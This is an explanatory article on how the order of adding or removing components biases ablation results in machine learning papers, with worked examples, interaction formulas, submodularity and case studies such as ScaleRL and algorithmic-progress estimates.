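# How the order of adding components biases ablation results in machine learning papers

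## What an ablation study measures

An ablation study estimates how much each part of a system contributes to its performance. The experimenter runs the system with and without a part and attributes the difference in score to that part. Machine learning papers rely on these studies because the methods they propose usually combine several changes, such as a filter on the training data, a new loss term (a quantity that training tries to reduce) and an extra stage of training. A part's measured contribution depends on which other parts were present and on how much effort researchers spent tuning each version of the system. Researchers add parts one after another, so the order can change which part appears to matter.

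Allen Newell introduced the term "ablation" for technical systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding, by analogy with removing parts of an organism in biology. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), deep learning researchers now apply the word to a wide range of experiments that aim to show a gain in performance or efficiency. *AblationBench* (2025), which tests how well AI systems plan ablations, allows an ablation to remove, replace or add a component.

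### Why readers want one

A paper's headline number measures the combined effect of several changes against a baseline, so it doesn't show which change produced the gain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the case that worries reviewers, in which 90% of the gain comes from a well-tuned baseline bundled with a new idea and the idea itself contributes little. Other teams also want to know which part of a method produced the gain, because each part takes engineering time and often computing power, and few teams will adopt them all. They use the ablation table to decide which part to adopt.

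An ablation table can't always show which component matters most. *YouRA* (2026) tested a system of AI agents that carry out research by removing four components one at a time: the tool layer, a step in which the agents reflect and redesign, the persistent record of the project's state, and a separate high-level controller. Each reduced system was compared with the full one on the same 30 combinations of language model and task. All four removals lowered the overall score, and all four drops remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. But no difference between any two of the drops came near significance, so the experiment could not rank the components. A team with time to build only one of them would learn very little about which to choose.

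### Components, settings and scores

A *component* is one separable part of a method, such as a loss term, a data filter or a training stage. The *baseline* is the system with none of the components under study, and the *full system* has all of them. Researchers decide where one component ends and the next begins, and what counts as removing one. Some components have to be replaced rather than simply removed. For example, a system cannot train without a loss function, so an experimenter testing a custom loss has to compare it with an ordinary one. Krishnamachari calls this a component swap and considers it the most rigorous design when a simple, natural substitute exists.

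Let S be a set of components, and v(S) the score of the system that contains exactly those components. The baseline's score is then v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. This notation leaves out two other things that affect the score.

An ablation result can depend on the *hyperparameters*, the training settings that researchers choose rather than the model learning them. A component may do well under one group of settings and badly under another. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built a small language model, lists the settings of its test model. They include a learning rate of 0.0005 (which controls the size of each adjustment to the model), 2,000 steps of gradual warm-up and batches of about 1.5 million tokens, or word fragments.

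The other is chance. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers a program uses, for example to set the model's initial state or to shuffle its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different scores. Krishnamachari points out that even runs with the same seed can differ, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time. The score from a single run is therefore one draw from a distribution, and v(S) is best understood as the average of that distribution under stated settings. Krishnamachari gives ten seeds as the practical minimum and calls thirty comfortable.

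The *marginal contribution* of component i to a set S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A component's marginal contribution depends on the set S of components it is added to, so "the contribution of the data filter" has no definite value until S is specified. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same difference to plan experiments for an AI research agent, and notes that the baseline and full-system scores alone don't determine how much a component adds to the others. For example, a method with two components might have a baseline score of 60 and a full-system score of 70. If the first component alone scores 64, adding the second raises the score by 6. If the first alone scores 72, adding the second lowers it by 2. Only a run with the first component alone can show which is the case.

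Some sets of components cannot be run. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one component builds a representation of the data and another is a training objective that uses this representation. The objective has no meaning without the representation, so it can only be tested with the representation in place. The representation may not improve the score until the objective is added. Wang and colleagues would judge the representation by whether it has the property that the objective needs, and they warn against discarding it just because it brought no gain by itself.

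### Three designs

Suppose a team proposes a method for training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The method has three components: a data filter (A), an extra loss term (B) and a step that averages the last few saved versions of the model (C). The score is the percentage of test requests that the chatbot handles correctly. The figures below are invented and don't include random variation.

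| Components present | Score | Designs that need this run |
|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 60 | add-one-in, cumulative addition |
| A | 66 | add-one-in, cumulative addition |
| B | 64 | add-one-in |
| C | 61 | add-one-in |
| A, B | 67 | cumulative addition, leave-one-out |
| A, C | 68 | leave-one-out |
| B, C | 66 | leave-one-out |
| A, B, C (full system) | 70 | cumulative addition, leave-one-out |

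In *add-one-in*, the team adds each component alone to the baseline. The filter raises the score from 60 to 66, a gain of 6 points. The loss term adds 4 points and the averaging step adds 1.

In *cumulative addition*, the team adds the components to the baseline one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and credits each with the gain at its step. In the order A, B, C, the gain is again 6 for the filter, 67 − 66 = 1 for the loss term and 70 − 67 = 3 for the averaging step.

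In *leave-one-out*, the team removes each component from the full system, leaving the others in place, and credits that component with the drop in score. The filter's credit is 70 − 66 = 4, the loss term's is 70 − 68 = 2 and the averaging step's is 70 − 67 = 3.

All of these numbers are correct marginal contributions, computed from the same eight scores. The loss term contributes 4 points, 1 point or 2 points, depending on the design. It contributes much more than the averaging step under add-one-in, but less under the other two designs. The full system beats the baseline by 10 points, but the credits add up to 11 under add-one-in and 9 under leave-one-out. The totals can differ from the gain because components can be redundant (they achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects) or synergistic (they achieve more). Under cumulative addition, the credits always add up to the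 total gain, since each step starts from the score where the previous step ended. A different order would divide the same 10 points differently, so the table is not a unique division of the gain among its causes.

Add-one-in ablation is useful to a reader who has the baseline and can add only one component. Leave-one-out ablation is useful to a reader who runs the full system and wants to remove one component. In a cumulative ablation, the result for the first component in the table is the same as in add-one-in, and the result for the last is the same as in leave-one-out. A row in between is useful to a reader who has already adopted every component above it and none below it.

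With n components, each design needs n + 1 configurations, so four in the example. Measuring both the add-one-in and the leave-one-out figures takes 2n + 2 configurations, or 22 for ten components. Measuring every possible marginal contribution takes all 2ⁿ sets, or 1,024 for ten components. Each configuration also needs several seeds. Hugging Face reports that one test run of its one-billion-parameter model took about a day and a half on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. At ten seeds per configuration, a leave-one-out study of three components on that model would take about 60 days on the same machine.

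Papers do not name these designs consistently. Krishnamachari uses "add-one-in" for cumulative addition, which starts from the baseline and adds components one at a time to obtain a "cumulative-gain decomposition". Readers who see the term in a paper should check whether each row of the table starts again from the baseline or builds on the row above.

### How methods get built

Most of the relevant runs happen while the method is still being developed, although the three designs suggest that a team finishes the method before choosing an experiment. In the usual procedure, as Hugging Face describes it, a team tests a promising change against the current baseline, integrates it if it works, and tests the next change against this new baseline. Hugging Face mentions removing the changes one at a time as an option for teams with enough computing power. Even without that step, the more than 100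 ablations for its model, together with debugging, used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

AI agents that do research follow the same keep-if-better rule, but theirs is written into the code. *Rehearse* (2026) gives pseudocode for a standard loop that proposes a change, runs the training, and commits the change if the metric improves or discards it otherwise. An agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026 worked this way on training runs of at most five minutes. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* reports that every change that helped became part of the new baseline, and that the agent accumulated 20 improvements to a model Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

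The procedure is a form of hill-climbing, a search that accepts a change only if it improves the current result. In *Automated Benchmark-Driven Design and Explanation of Hyperparameter Optimizers*, Moosbauer, Binder and colleagues (2021) liken the way human researchers design algorithms to a "manual stochastic local search on the meta level". Early choices become fixed, and researchers rarely question them later. Moosbauer and colleagues add that it is often hard to determine afterwards which components of the resulting algorithm make a difference.

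Keep-if-better also produces a cumulative table. Each accepted change leaves one run from just before it and one from just after, and the differences between these runs fill the table's rows in the order the changes were discovered. Researchers could report the components in a different order, but that would require new runs. They also tune settings between steps, so a component added late is tested with settings chosen to suit the earlier ones.

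Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, published an unusually complete record of improving a network one change at a time. Their agent worked on an image-recognition network, committing or discarding each change, and raised its accuracy on a standard test from 69.67% to 96.59%. They divided the 26.92-point gain among the accepted changes, crediting each with the improvement measured when the agent found it. The first accepted change, which added a feedforward layer (a standard building block) to the network's attention blocks, is credited with 21.41 points, or 79.5% of the gain. The adjustments to the training recipe over the next few dozen experiments are credited with 2.58 points in total.

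In the same record's 39th experiment, when the network had already reached about 95% accuracy, the agent took feedforward layers out again, and accuracy fell by 1.07 points. The removal may not have covered every block that the original change touched, so the two figures are not exact opposites. The gap between 21.41 and 1.07 is still wide enough to show how much a component's credit can depend on when someone measures it. Someone who read only the discovery table would credit the feedforward layer with four-fifths of the method's improvement.

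### The analyst's order and the order of training

"Order" can also mean the sequence in which many machine learning methods run their training stages, which is unrelated to how credit is divided among components. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a typical pipeline for turning a raw language model into one that reasons. It starts with mid-training (further training on selected data), followed by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers). This sequence is part of the method, so moving reinforcement learning to the front creates a different system, which may well behave differently and needs its own score.

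The order in which an analyst adds stages determines only which pipelines are compared. The training sequence stays fixed, and v(S) is the score of a pipeline that runs the stages in S in their usual sequence and skips the rest. For example, an analyst may start with reinforcement learning alone, then measure what supervised fine-tuning adds when it runs before reinforcement learning, and then add the other two stages. Four stages allow 24 such orders, all of which end with the same full pipeline and the same final model.

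The order in which a pipeline's stages run is easy to confuse with the order in which an ablation adds them. Researchers normally save the model after each stage, and they can score those saved models to produce a cumulative table without further training. The table's rows follow the order of the stages, which makes that order of analysis seem like the only one. A leave-one-out table requires more training. If the analyst drops mid-training from a four-stage pipeline, the three later stages have to run again from a different starting point. Dropping supervised fine-tuning means repeating two stages, dropping preference optimization means repeating one, and dropping the last stage requires no new training. That makes six extra stage runs with a single seed.

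## Why a component's effect depends on what is already there

In the chatbot example, the loss term adds 4 points when it is the only component and 1 point when the data filter is already in place. Statisticians call this an *interaction*: the effect of one component depends on whether another is present. For two components A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

Here v(AB) is the score with both components. The formula can be written as [v(AB) − v(A)] − [v(B) − v(∅)], which is B's contribution when A is present minus B's contribution when A is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so A changes the value of B by as much as B changes the value of A. The formula also equals the joint gain of the two components minus the sum of their separate gains. The components are redundant if the interaction is negative, additive if it is zero, and synergistic if it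 is positive.

### Two components

The two pairs below are invented. Both start from a baseline of 50 and reach 60.

| | Redundant pair | Synergistic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50 | 50 |
| A alone | 58 | 51 |
| B alone | 57 | 52 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Value of B if added first | 7 | 2 |
| Value of B if added second | 2 | 9 |
| Interaction | −5 | +7 |

In the redundant pair, B is credited with 2 of the 10 points if A is added first, but 7 if B is added first. In the synergistic pair, whichever component is added second gets most of the credit.

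The redundant pair's numbers can arise simply because A and B correct some of the same answers. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the baseline answers 50 correctly. A corrects 8 of the wrong answers, and B corrects 7, including 5 that A also corrects. Together they correct 8 + 7 − 5 = 10, so the interaction is −5, the negative of the overlap. In the synergistic pair, A alone corrects 1 answer, B alone corrects 2 others, and 7 more become correct only when both components are present.

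Synergy is a problem for teams that follow the keep-if-better rule. If random variation hides gains smaller than 3 points, such a team would see no gain from A or B alone, discard both, and never reach 60. Redundancy doesn't cause this failure, though the team may keep a component that adds very little.

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks face the same difficulty when they switch off parts of a trained model. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a program that recognizes French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the program's output, but replacing all the words changes it completely, so a leave-one-out test would make every word look unimportant. They warn that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming there are none.

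*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured redundancy of this kind in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Some of the model's attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) supply the name, and backup heads take over when the experimenter disables these primary heads. The intact model favored the right name by a margin of 2.57. Disabling the three primary heads reduced the margin by only 0.28. Disabling all eleven primary and backup heads reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect roughly matched the sum.

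### Three or more components

With more components, each one can join many different sets. A general rule about order exists only if a component's contribution moves in one direction as the set grows. A score is *submodular* if contributions never increase as the set grows, a property that Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes as diminishing returns. In symbols, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any component i outside T,

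v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Talagrand-Type Correlation Inequalities for Submodular and Supermodular Functions on the Hypercube*, use an equivalent condition on pairs. For any two components i and j, and any set S of the others,

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the interaction of i and j, measured with S already in place. This condition is enough because we can enlarge S to T one component at a time. Each added component j changes i's contribution by the interaction of i and j, given the components already present. If none of these interactions is positive, i's contribution never increases.

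Two consequences follow for ablation tables. Let N be the full set of components. Every set that i can join contains the empty set and lies within N without i, so

leave-one-out credit ≤ i's contribution to any set ≤ add-one-in credit

Under submodularity, then, a component added late looks weaker than it would alone (or at best equally strong), and leave-one-out gives each component its lowest value. The other consequence concerns totals. The credits in a cumulative table always add up to the whole gain. Replacing each of them with the component's leave-one-out credit can only lower the sum, and replacing each with the add-one-in credit can only raise it:

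sum of leave-one-out credits ≤ v(N) − v(∅) ≤ sum of add-one-in credits

The redundant pair gives 5 ≤ 10 ≤ 15.

If a component's contribution never decreases as the set grows, the score is *supermodular* and these inequalities reverse. Components added late look stronger than they would alone, and leave-one-out gives each component its highest value. In the synergistic pair, the add-one-in credits sum to 3, the gain from adding both is 10, and the leave-one-out credits sum to 17.

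A cumulative table with shrinking gains doesn't establish submodularity. A team that adds its best component first will see smaller gains afterwards even if the components are additive. Testing for submodularity requires comparing the gains from adding the same component to different sets, and a cumulative table contains only one gain per component.

Two components are always redundant, synergistic or additive, but among three, some pairs can be redundant and others synergistic. In the chatbot example, the data filter and loss term are redundant, with an interaction of −3 points, while the averaging step has a synergy of 1 point with each of them. The filter contributes 6 points alone, 3 when the loss term is present, 7 when the averaging step is present and 4 when both are. Add-one-in gives 6 and leave-one-out gives 4, although the filter's contribution ranges from 3 to 7. With mixed interactions,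 neither design reliably gives a component's highest or lowest contribution, and a late position in the table can make a component look either weaker or stronger.

How two components interact can also depend on a third. Bilmes illustrates this with the prices people would pay for drinks and what goes in them. Without tea, lemon and milk together are worth the sum of their separate prices. For someone who has tea, each is worth less if the other is there too, because lemon curdles milk.

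Proving that a score is submodular for ten components requires testing all 1,024 configurations. Disproving it takes only four, if they show one pair with a positive interaction. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a test based on totals, which is to remove a group of parts together and compare the effect with the sum of the single-removal effects. If the two differ, there is an interaction somewhere in the group, but if they match, either there are no interactions or they cancel out. In the chatbot example, the totals satisfy the submodular inequality, 9 ≤ 10 ≤ 11, although the score is not submodular.

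A leave-one-out table and a baseline score are enough to test whether a score can be submodular, meaning that a component never adds more when other components are already present. In *CADENCE*, Jha and Kumar (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a larger one at solving math problems. Averaged over five seeds, their full system solved 69.8% of a standard set of word problems. Nine single removals lowered the score by 0.6 to 3.5 points each, and these losses sum to 18.5 points. Removing all of the method's additions together lowered it by only 6.7 points, to 63.1%. One of the nine components, a technique for making training less noisy, seems to belong to the underlying baseline, but the losses from the other eight still sum to 16.6 points, so the score can't be submodular. The average leave-one-out loss is about 2 points per component, whereas the average gain in any cumulative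 table from the same baseline would be less than 1. A team that adopted a single component because of its leave-one-out result could easily gain less than it expected.

Jha and Kumar correctly infer positive interactions, but they wrongly write that the whole is greater than the sum of the removals. In their results, the whole is 6.7 and the removals sum to 18.5, and the interactions are positive because the whole is smaller.

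*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. Its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions of a map, from 0 to 1. Removing each of four components on its own lowered the score by a combined 0.0284, while the full model beat the bare backbone, the network it was built on, by 0.0925. The researchers take this to mean that the components' contributions overlap. That may be right, but they never trained a model with all four components disabled, so other differences between the bare backbone and the full model may explain part of the gap. They also ran each variant with only one seed, and the smallest of the four drops, 0.0018, is well below the 0.005 that they consider distinguishable from noise.

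Sengupta (2026) measured interactions more directly in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, training a small language model with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five published improvements and using two seeds for each. The score was the model's loss on unseen text in nats, a unit of prediction error, so lower is better. Six of the ten pairs of improvements had interactions larger than the estimated margin of noise. Two of those were redundant and four were synergistic, so neither general rule holds for this model.

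How much a component helps can depend on the rest of the model. Sengupta's averages imply that Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, reduced the loss by about 0.063 nats when the model had ordinary attention layers and by 0.038 when a different kind of memory layer replaced most of them. Another example involves mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Extra normalization, which rescales the signals passing through the network, reduced the loss by 0.031 nats in models with these layers and by 0.008 in models without them. These figures assume that three-way interactions are small. The experiment included only half of the possible combinations of its five changes, so it can't separate the interaction of two changes from a three-way interaction among the other three.

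Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine. This is fair for the mixture-of-experts layers, which reduced the loss by 0.098 nats on average. It is less fair for the extra normalization, which had an average effect of 0.019 nats, because adding the experts changed that effect by 0.022 nats. Another of the five improvements, a gate on the output of the attention layers, reduced the loss by 0.019 nats when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, in a comparison with one seed. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate made no measurable difference, so someone who tested each component only by adding it alone to the baseline would have kept the gate for a benefit it didn't have on average.

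Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they are calculated from four noisy scores instead of two. If the scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of s, the difference between two has a standard error of about 1.4s, and an interaction has a standard error of 2s. A team therefore needs twice as many seeds per configuration to measure an interaction as precisely as a single effect. Sengupta reduced the number of seeds needed by choosing a balanced set of combinations, so that every run contributed to every estimate.

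### The scale of measurement

Whether two components interact can depend on the units of the score. Suppose a developer puts three safety filters in front of a chatbot. Each filter independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it, so an attack that passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the next.

| Filters in place | Attacks that succeed | Drop in percentage points | Reduction factor |
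|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 |

The filters look highly redundant when the score is the percentage of attacks stopped. Two filters have an interaction of 99 − 90 − 90 + 0 = −81 percentage points, and leave-one-out credits each of the three with 0.9 points, or 2.7 in total, out of a gain of 99.9. But each filter cuts the attack success rate tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, each lowers the base-10 logarithm of the success rate by 1, so the interaction is zero. The third filter looks a hundred times weaker than the first only because it is added last and its effect is measured in percentage points.

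Both scales are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. If the operator expects a million attacks, the first filter prevents 900,000 successes, the second 90,000 and the third 9,000, and the operator should weigh those numbers against the cost of each filter. An attacker who keeps trying new attacks until one works needs 10 attempts on average against one filter, 100 against two and 1,000 against three. Each filter multiplies the average number of attempts by 10, so the third is as useful as the first for stopping that attacker.

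The logarithmic scale also helps distinguish real overlap from a floor effect, in which the score is already so close to its lowest possible value that it has little room to fall. Suppose the second filter misses many of the same attacks as the first and stops only half of those that get past it. The success rate then falls from 10% to 5%, a factor of 2 instead of 10, so the filters are redundant on the logarithmic scale as well.

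Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a component's effect also depends on how accurate the model already is. In Safdar and Saadeldin's record, adding feedforward layers raised accuracy by 21.41 points, while removing them later lowered it by 1.07, a 20-fold difference. The addition cut the error rate from 30.33% to 8.92%, a factor of 3.4, while the removal raised it from about 5% to about 6%, a factor of 1.2. Measured in logarithms of the error rate, the addition's effect is about six times as large as the removal's, not 20 times. The ceiling therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest must come from elsewhere, such as the other changes made in between.

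A score can also create synergy between components. Suppose a model must get two steps right to complete a task, and it succeeds at each step half of the time, independently, so it completes 25% of tasks. Component A raises the success rate of the first step to 90%, and component B does the same for the second. Either one alone raises the completion rate to 45%, and both raise it to 81%. The interaction is 81 − 45 − 45 + 25 = +16 points, although each component multiplies the completion rate by 1.8 whether or not the other is present. On a harder test, the baseline and both single-component systems might all score zero, so the whole gain would appear when the second component is added. Taking logarithms of the scores doesn't help there, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers need a test that gives credit for partial progress.

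Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If B raises the score without A and lowers it with A, it does so on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. The rankings in an add-one-in or leave-one-out table also stay the same when the scale changes, because each design compares every variant with the same system. Rankings in a cumulative table may change, because each row starts from a different score. For example, the three filters have equal effects on a log scale but very different effects in points.

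Whether components reinforce or duplicate each other can also depend on the test data. *CONCORD-Rec* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored all eight combinations of three components of a video recommendation system. On clean data, the components' separate gains in a ranking score summed to 0.00147 and their joint gain was 0.00266, so they were synergistic. When the system received conflicting information about 30% of the content, the separate gains summed to 0.00972 and the joint gain was 0.00932, so the components were slightly redundant. These figures deserve some caution because the paper reports a gain of 4% in all 20 of its main comparisons with earlier systems, and experimental results are rarely so uniform.

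### Joint and separate gains in language model pretraining

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studies how far improved training methods have reduced the computation needed to train language models. It expresses each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation has a gain of 2x. The gains from independent improvements should multiply, so two methods that each halve the computation should together give a gain of 4x.

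Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older type that reads text one token at a time. All the changes together gave a measured gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times. This difference would mean that the improvements overlap if the researchers had added each one separately to the old system, but their appendices show that they mostly removed each one separately from the new system.

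The single-component experiments were leave-one-out removals carried out as swaps. Each started from the modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one component with an older alternative. The measured effect was how much more computation the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. The older position encoding, which tells the network the order of the words, required 1.44 times as much computation, and the older activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, required 1.17 times as much. Moving the normalization step from before each layer to after it required 1.87 times as much, and changing the type of normalization required 1.09 times as much. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The description of the starting model is inconsistent, because it mentions the older activation function where the modern Transformer has the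 newer one. The activation function test may therefore have been an addition, but even then the other modern components were present.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with older forms of all four components (activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule). Multiplying the components' individual effects predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. This difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between the predicted and actual gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, because both totals include the same measured factor of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer.

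Logarithms show why the direction of the experiment matters. Let L(S) be the logarithm of the efficiency of the system with components S, relative to the old system, so that L(∅) = 0. Multiplying gains is the same as adding their logarithms. With two components, the excess of the predicted gain over the measured joint gain is

- for additions: L(A) + L(B) − L(AB) = −I(A, B)
- for removals: [L(AB) − L(B)] + [L(AB) − L(A)] − L(AB) = +I(A, B)

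The same excess therefore means redundancy if the single effects came from adding components and synergy if they came from removing them. In both columns of the invented example below, each single experiment gives a factor of 3, so multiplication predicts a joint gain of 9, but the joint gain is only 3.

| Components present | Efficiency if the single effects are additions | Efficiency if the single effects are removals |
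|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 |

If two components together triple a system's efficiency, the effect of each can depend on whether the other is present. When adding either one to the old system gives the whole gain, the other is superfluous. When removing either one from the full system loses the whole gain, neither helps without the other. A team with the old system and time for one change would triple its efficiency in the first case and gain nothing in the second.

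For the four Transformer components, the base-10 logarithms of the effects of removing each one alone sum to 0.55, while the logarithm of the joint gain is 0.12. Because the sum exceeds the total, the effects can't be submodular, as was also true of Jha and Kumar's results. On the logarithmic scale, the components are synergistic on balance, though some pairs may still be redundant. Gundlach and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing a single swap to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

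The size of this synergy is much less certain than its direction. The joint gain of 1.33 times comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the single effects come from runs at one size. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report a joint gain of 2.7 times from individual training runs, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison. The predicted gain of 3.55 times is 2.7 times as large as the fitted figure, but only 1.3 times as large as the one in the footnote. If the joint gain is 1.33 times, reverting the position encoding alone did more damage than reverting all four components, so the three further reversions must have helped. This odd result disappears if the joint gain is 2.7 times.

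Tuning may also have inflated the single effects. The researchers normally tried three learning rates for each single swap and extended the search if the best one lay outside that range. For the curves used to calculate the 1.33 figure, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes. A swapped model that missed its best learning rate would seem to need more computation than it did, which would make the effect of the component it lacked look larger.

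In their account of historical progress, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the components' individual gains by the same factor on a logarithmic scale so that they add up to the measured joint gain. This makes the total correct but assumes that synergy accounts for the same fraction of every component's measured effect. They can't test this assumption with their experiments because they measured the components only in nearly modern systems and never added one alone to the Retro Transformer. Other ways of dividing the gain would also need those missing runs. One is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over all orders of adding the components.

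## When adding and removing give different answers

Add-one-in asks whether a component helps a plain system. Leave-one-out asks whether the finished system still needs it. Gundlach and colleagues relied almost entirely on removals, but a team that runs both designs can measure how far the two answers differ. For component i in the full set N, the leave-one-out credit minus the add-one-in credit is

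[v(N) − v(N without i)] − [v({i}) − v(∅)]

This is the same interaction formula, with all the other components treated as one block. A negative value means the component is redundant with the rest of the system, and a positive value means synergy. Identifying which of the other components are responsible takes further runs with smaller groups.

### A training recipe tested in both directions

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran both designs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, and combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL.

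A technique that learns quickly can look best early in training and then level off below its rivals. To separate speed from final performance, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent so far, R(C) is the share of successful attempts at 1,000 held-out problems, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point. For the full recipe, the fitted values are A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The curve therefore reaches 65% of its total gain at 3,500 GPU-hours and 97% at 16,000.

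The first tests ran for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues began by adopting a more efficient way to generate answers while training continues. They then tested six other design choices separately against this new baseline, so these were add-one-in tests with one improvement already in place.

One of the six was a fix for numerical precision. This kind of training runs the model in two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that updates the model. They round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training objective uses the ratio of these two probabilities, so the rounding errors distort it. The fix makes both programs compute the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, and it raised the ceiling A from 0.52 to 0.61.

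A new loss, CISPO, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. It replaced the baseline's loss, which came from DAPO, an earlier recipe whose ablation table adds its components in one order. DAPO's loss can exclude a token from the update if the token's probability ratio moves too far from 1, while CISPO caps the ratio and keeps the token.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and ran the leave-one-out tests, returning one choice at a time to its baseline version and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings barely moved. Three repeated runs of the full recipe had given values of A that varied by at most 0.015, so the researchers took 0.02 as the margin of error, and every removal stayed within it. For the precision fix, the two designs give these ceilings:

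| | Other changes absent | Other changes present |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precision fix | 0.52 | about 0.61 |
| With the precision fix | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The interaction between the fix and the rest of the recipe is about −0.09, which is as large as the whole gain. The fix alone matches the full recipe's performance, and so do the other changes without the fix. The fix is therefore worth adopting early when starting from the plain baseline, but someone training this model with the full recipe could drop it and see little difference.

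Since the ceilings were so similar, Khatri and colleagues compared efficiency instead. They fixed A at its average across all the runs, refitted the curves and compared the values of B. The full recipe had a B of 2.01, and the version with DAPO's loss had 1.77. If both had the same midpoint, the full recipe would reach 90% of its gain at 3.0 times the midpoint computation, and the DAPO version would need 3.5 times, or about 16% more computation. The new loss therefore appeared to raise the ceiling when the researchers added it, but removing it suggested that it modestly reduced the computation needed.

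### Keeping components that look redundant

Khatri and colleagues argue that results like these don't justify dropping a component, because a choice that seems redundant in the combined recipe may provide stability that becomes decisive in other settings.

The evidence for the precision fix is good. It brings large gains with losses like DAPO's. The researchers also removed it from the full recipe on Llama-4 Scout, a larger model with mixture-of-experts layers. Scout did better with the fix, so the same leave-one-out test gave a different result than on the first model.

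The baseline's behavior also fits their explanation. It becomes unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers exceed the length limit. With the precision fix, it stays stable until about 6,000 GPU-hours, and with CISPO until about 7,000. The full recipe includes several such fixes, so it can lose one and remain stable.

This instability also makes the 0.52 ceiling less certain. The researchers excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run from the fit and tested the model every 100 training steps, which leaves roughly 13 points before the baseline breaks down. They extrapolated the baseline's ceiling from those points to an amount of compute that the baseline could never use. The 0.09 gain may partly reflect a more stable run rather than a higher ceiling.

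Two later papers give mixed support for precision as a general safeguard. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), reinforcement learning with standard 16-bit arithmetic collapsed on all four models tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping 32-bit numbers in the part of the training program that handles word positions prevented every collapse. ScaleRL's fix applies to the last layer instead, so the experiment shows that rounding matters but doesn't test that layer. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pilot that kept a 32-bit copy of a robot-control model's weights so that small updates would not be lost to rounding. Both versions of the training still collapsed on at least one task, apparently because the learning rate was too high once the updates took full effect.

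CISPO needs much less tuning than DAPO's loss, an advantage that the leave-one-out test could not detect. The limit at which DAPO's loss starts to exclude tokens affects the performance ceiling, so a team has to find a good value, whereas CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Khatri and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned DAPO loss can reach a similar ceiling.

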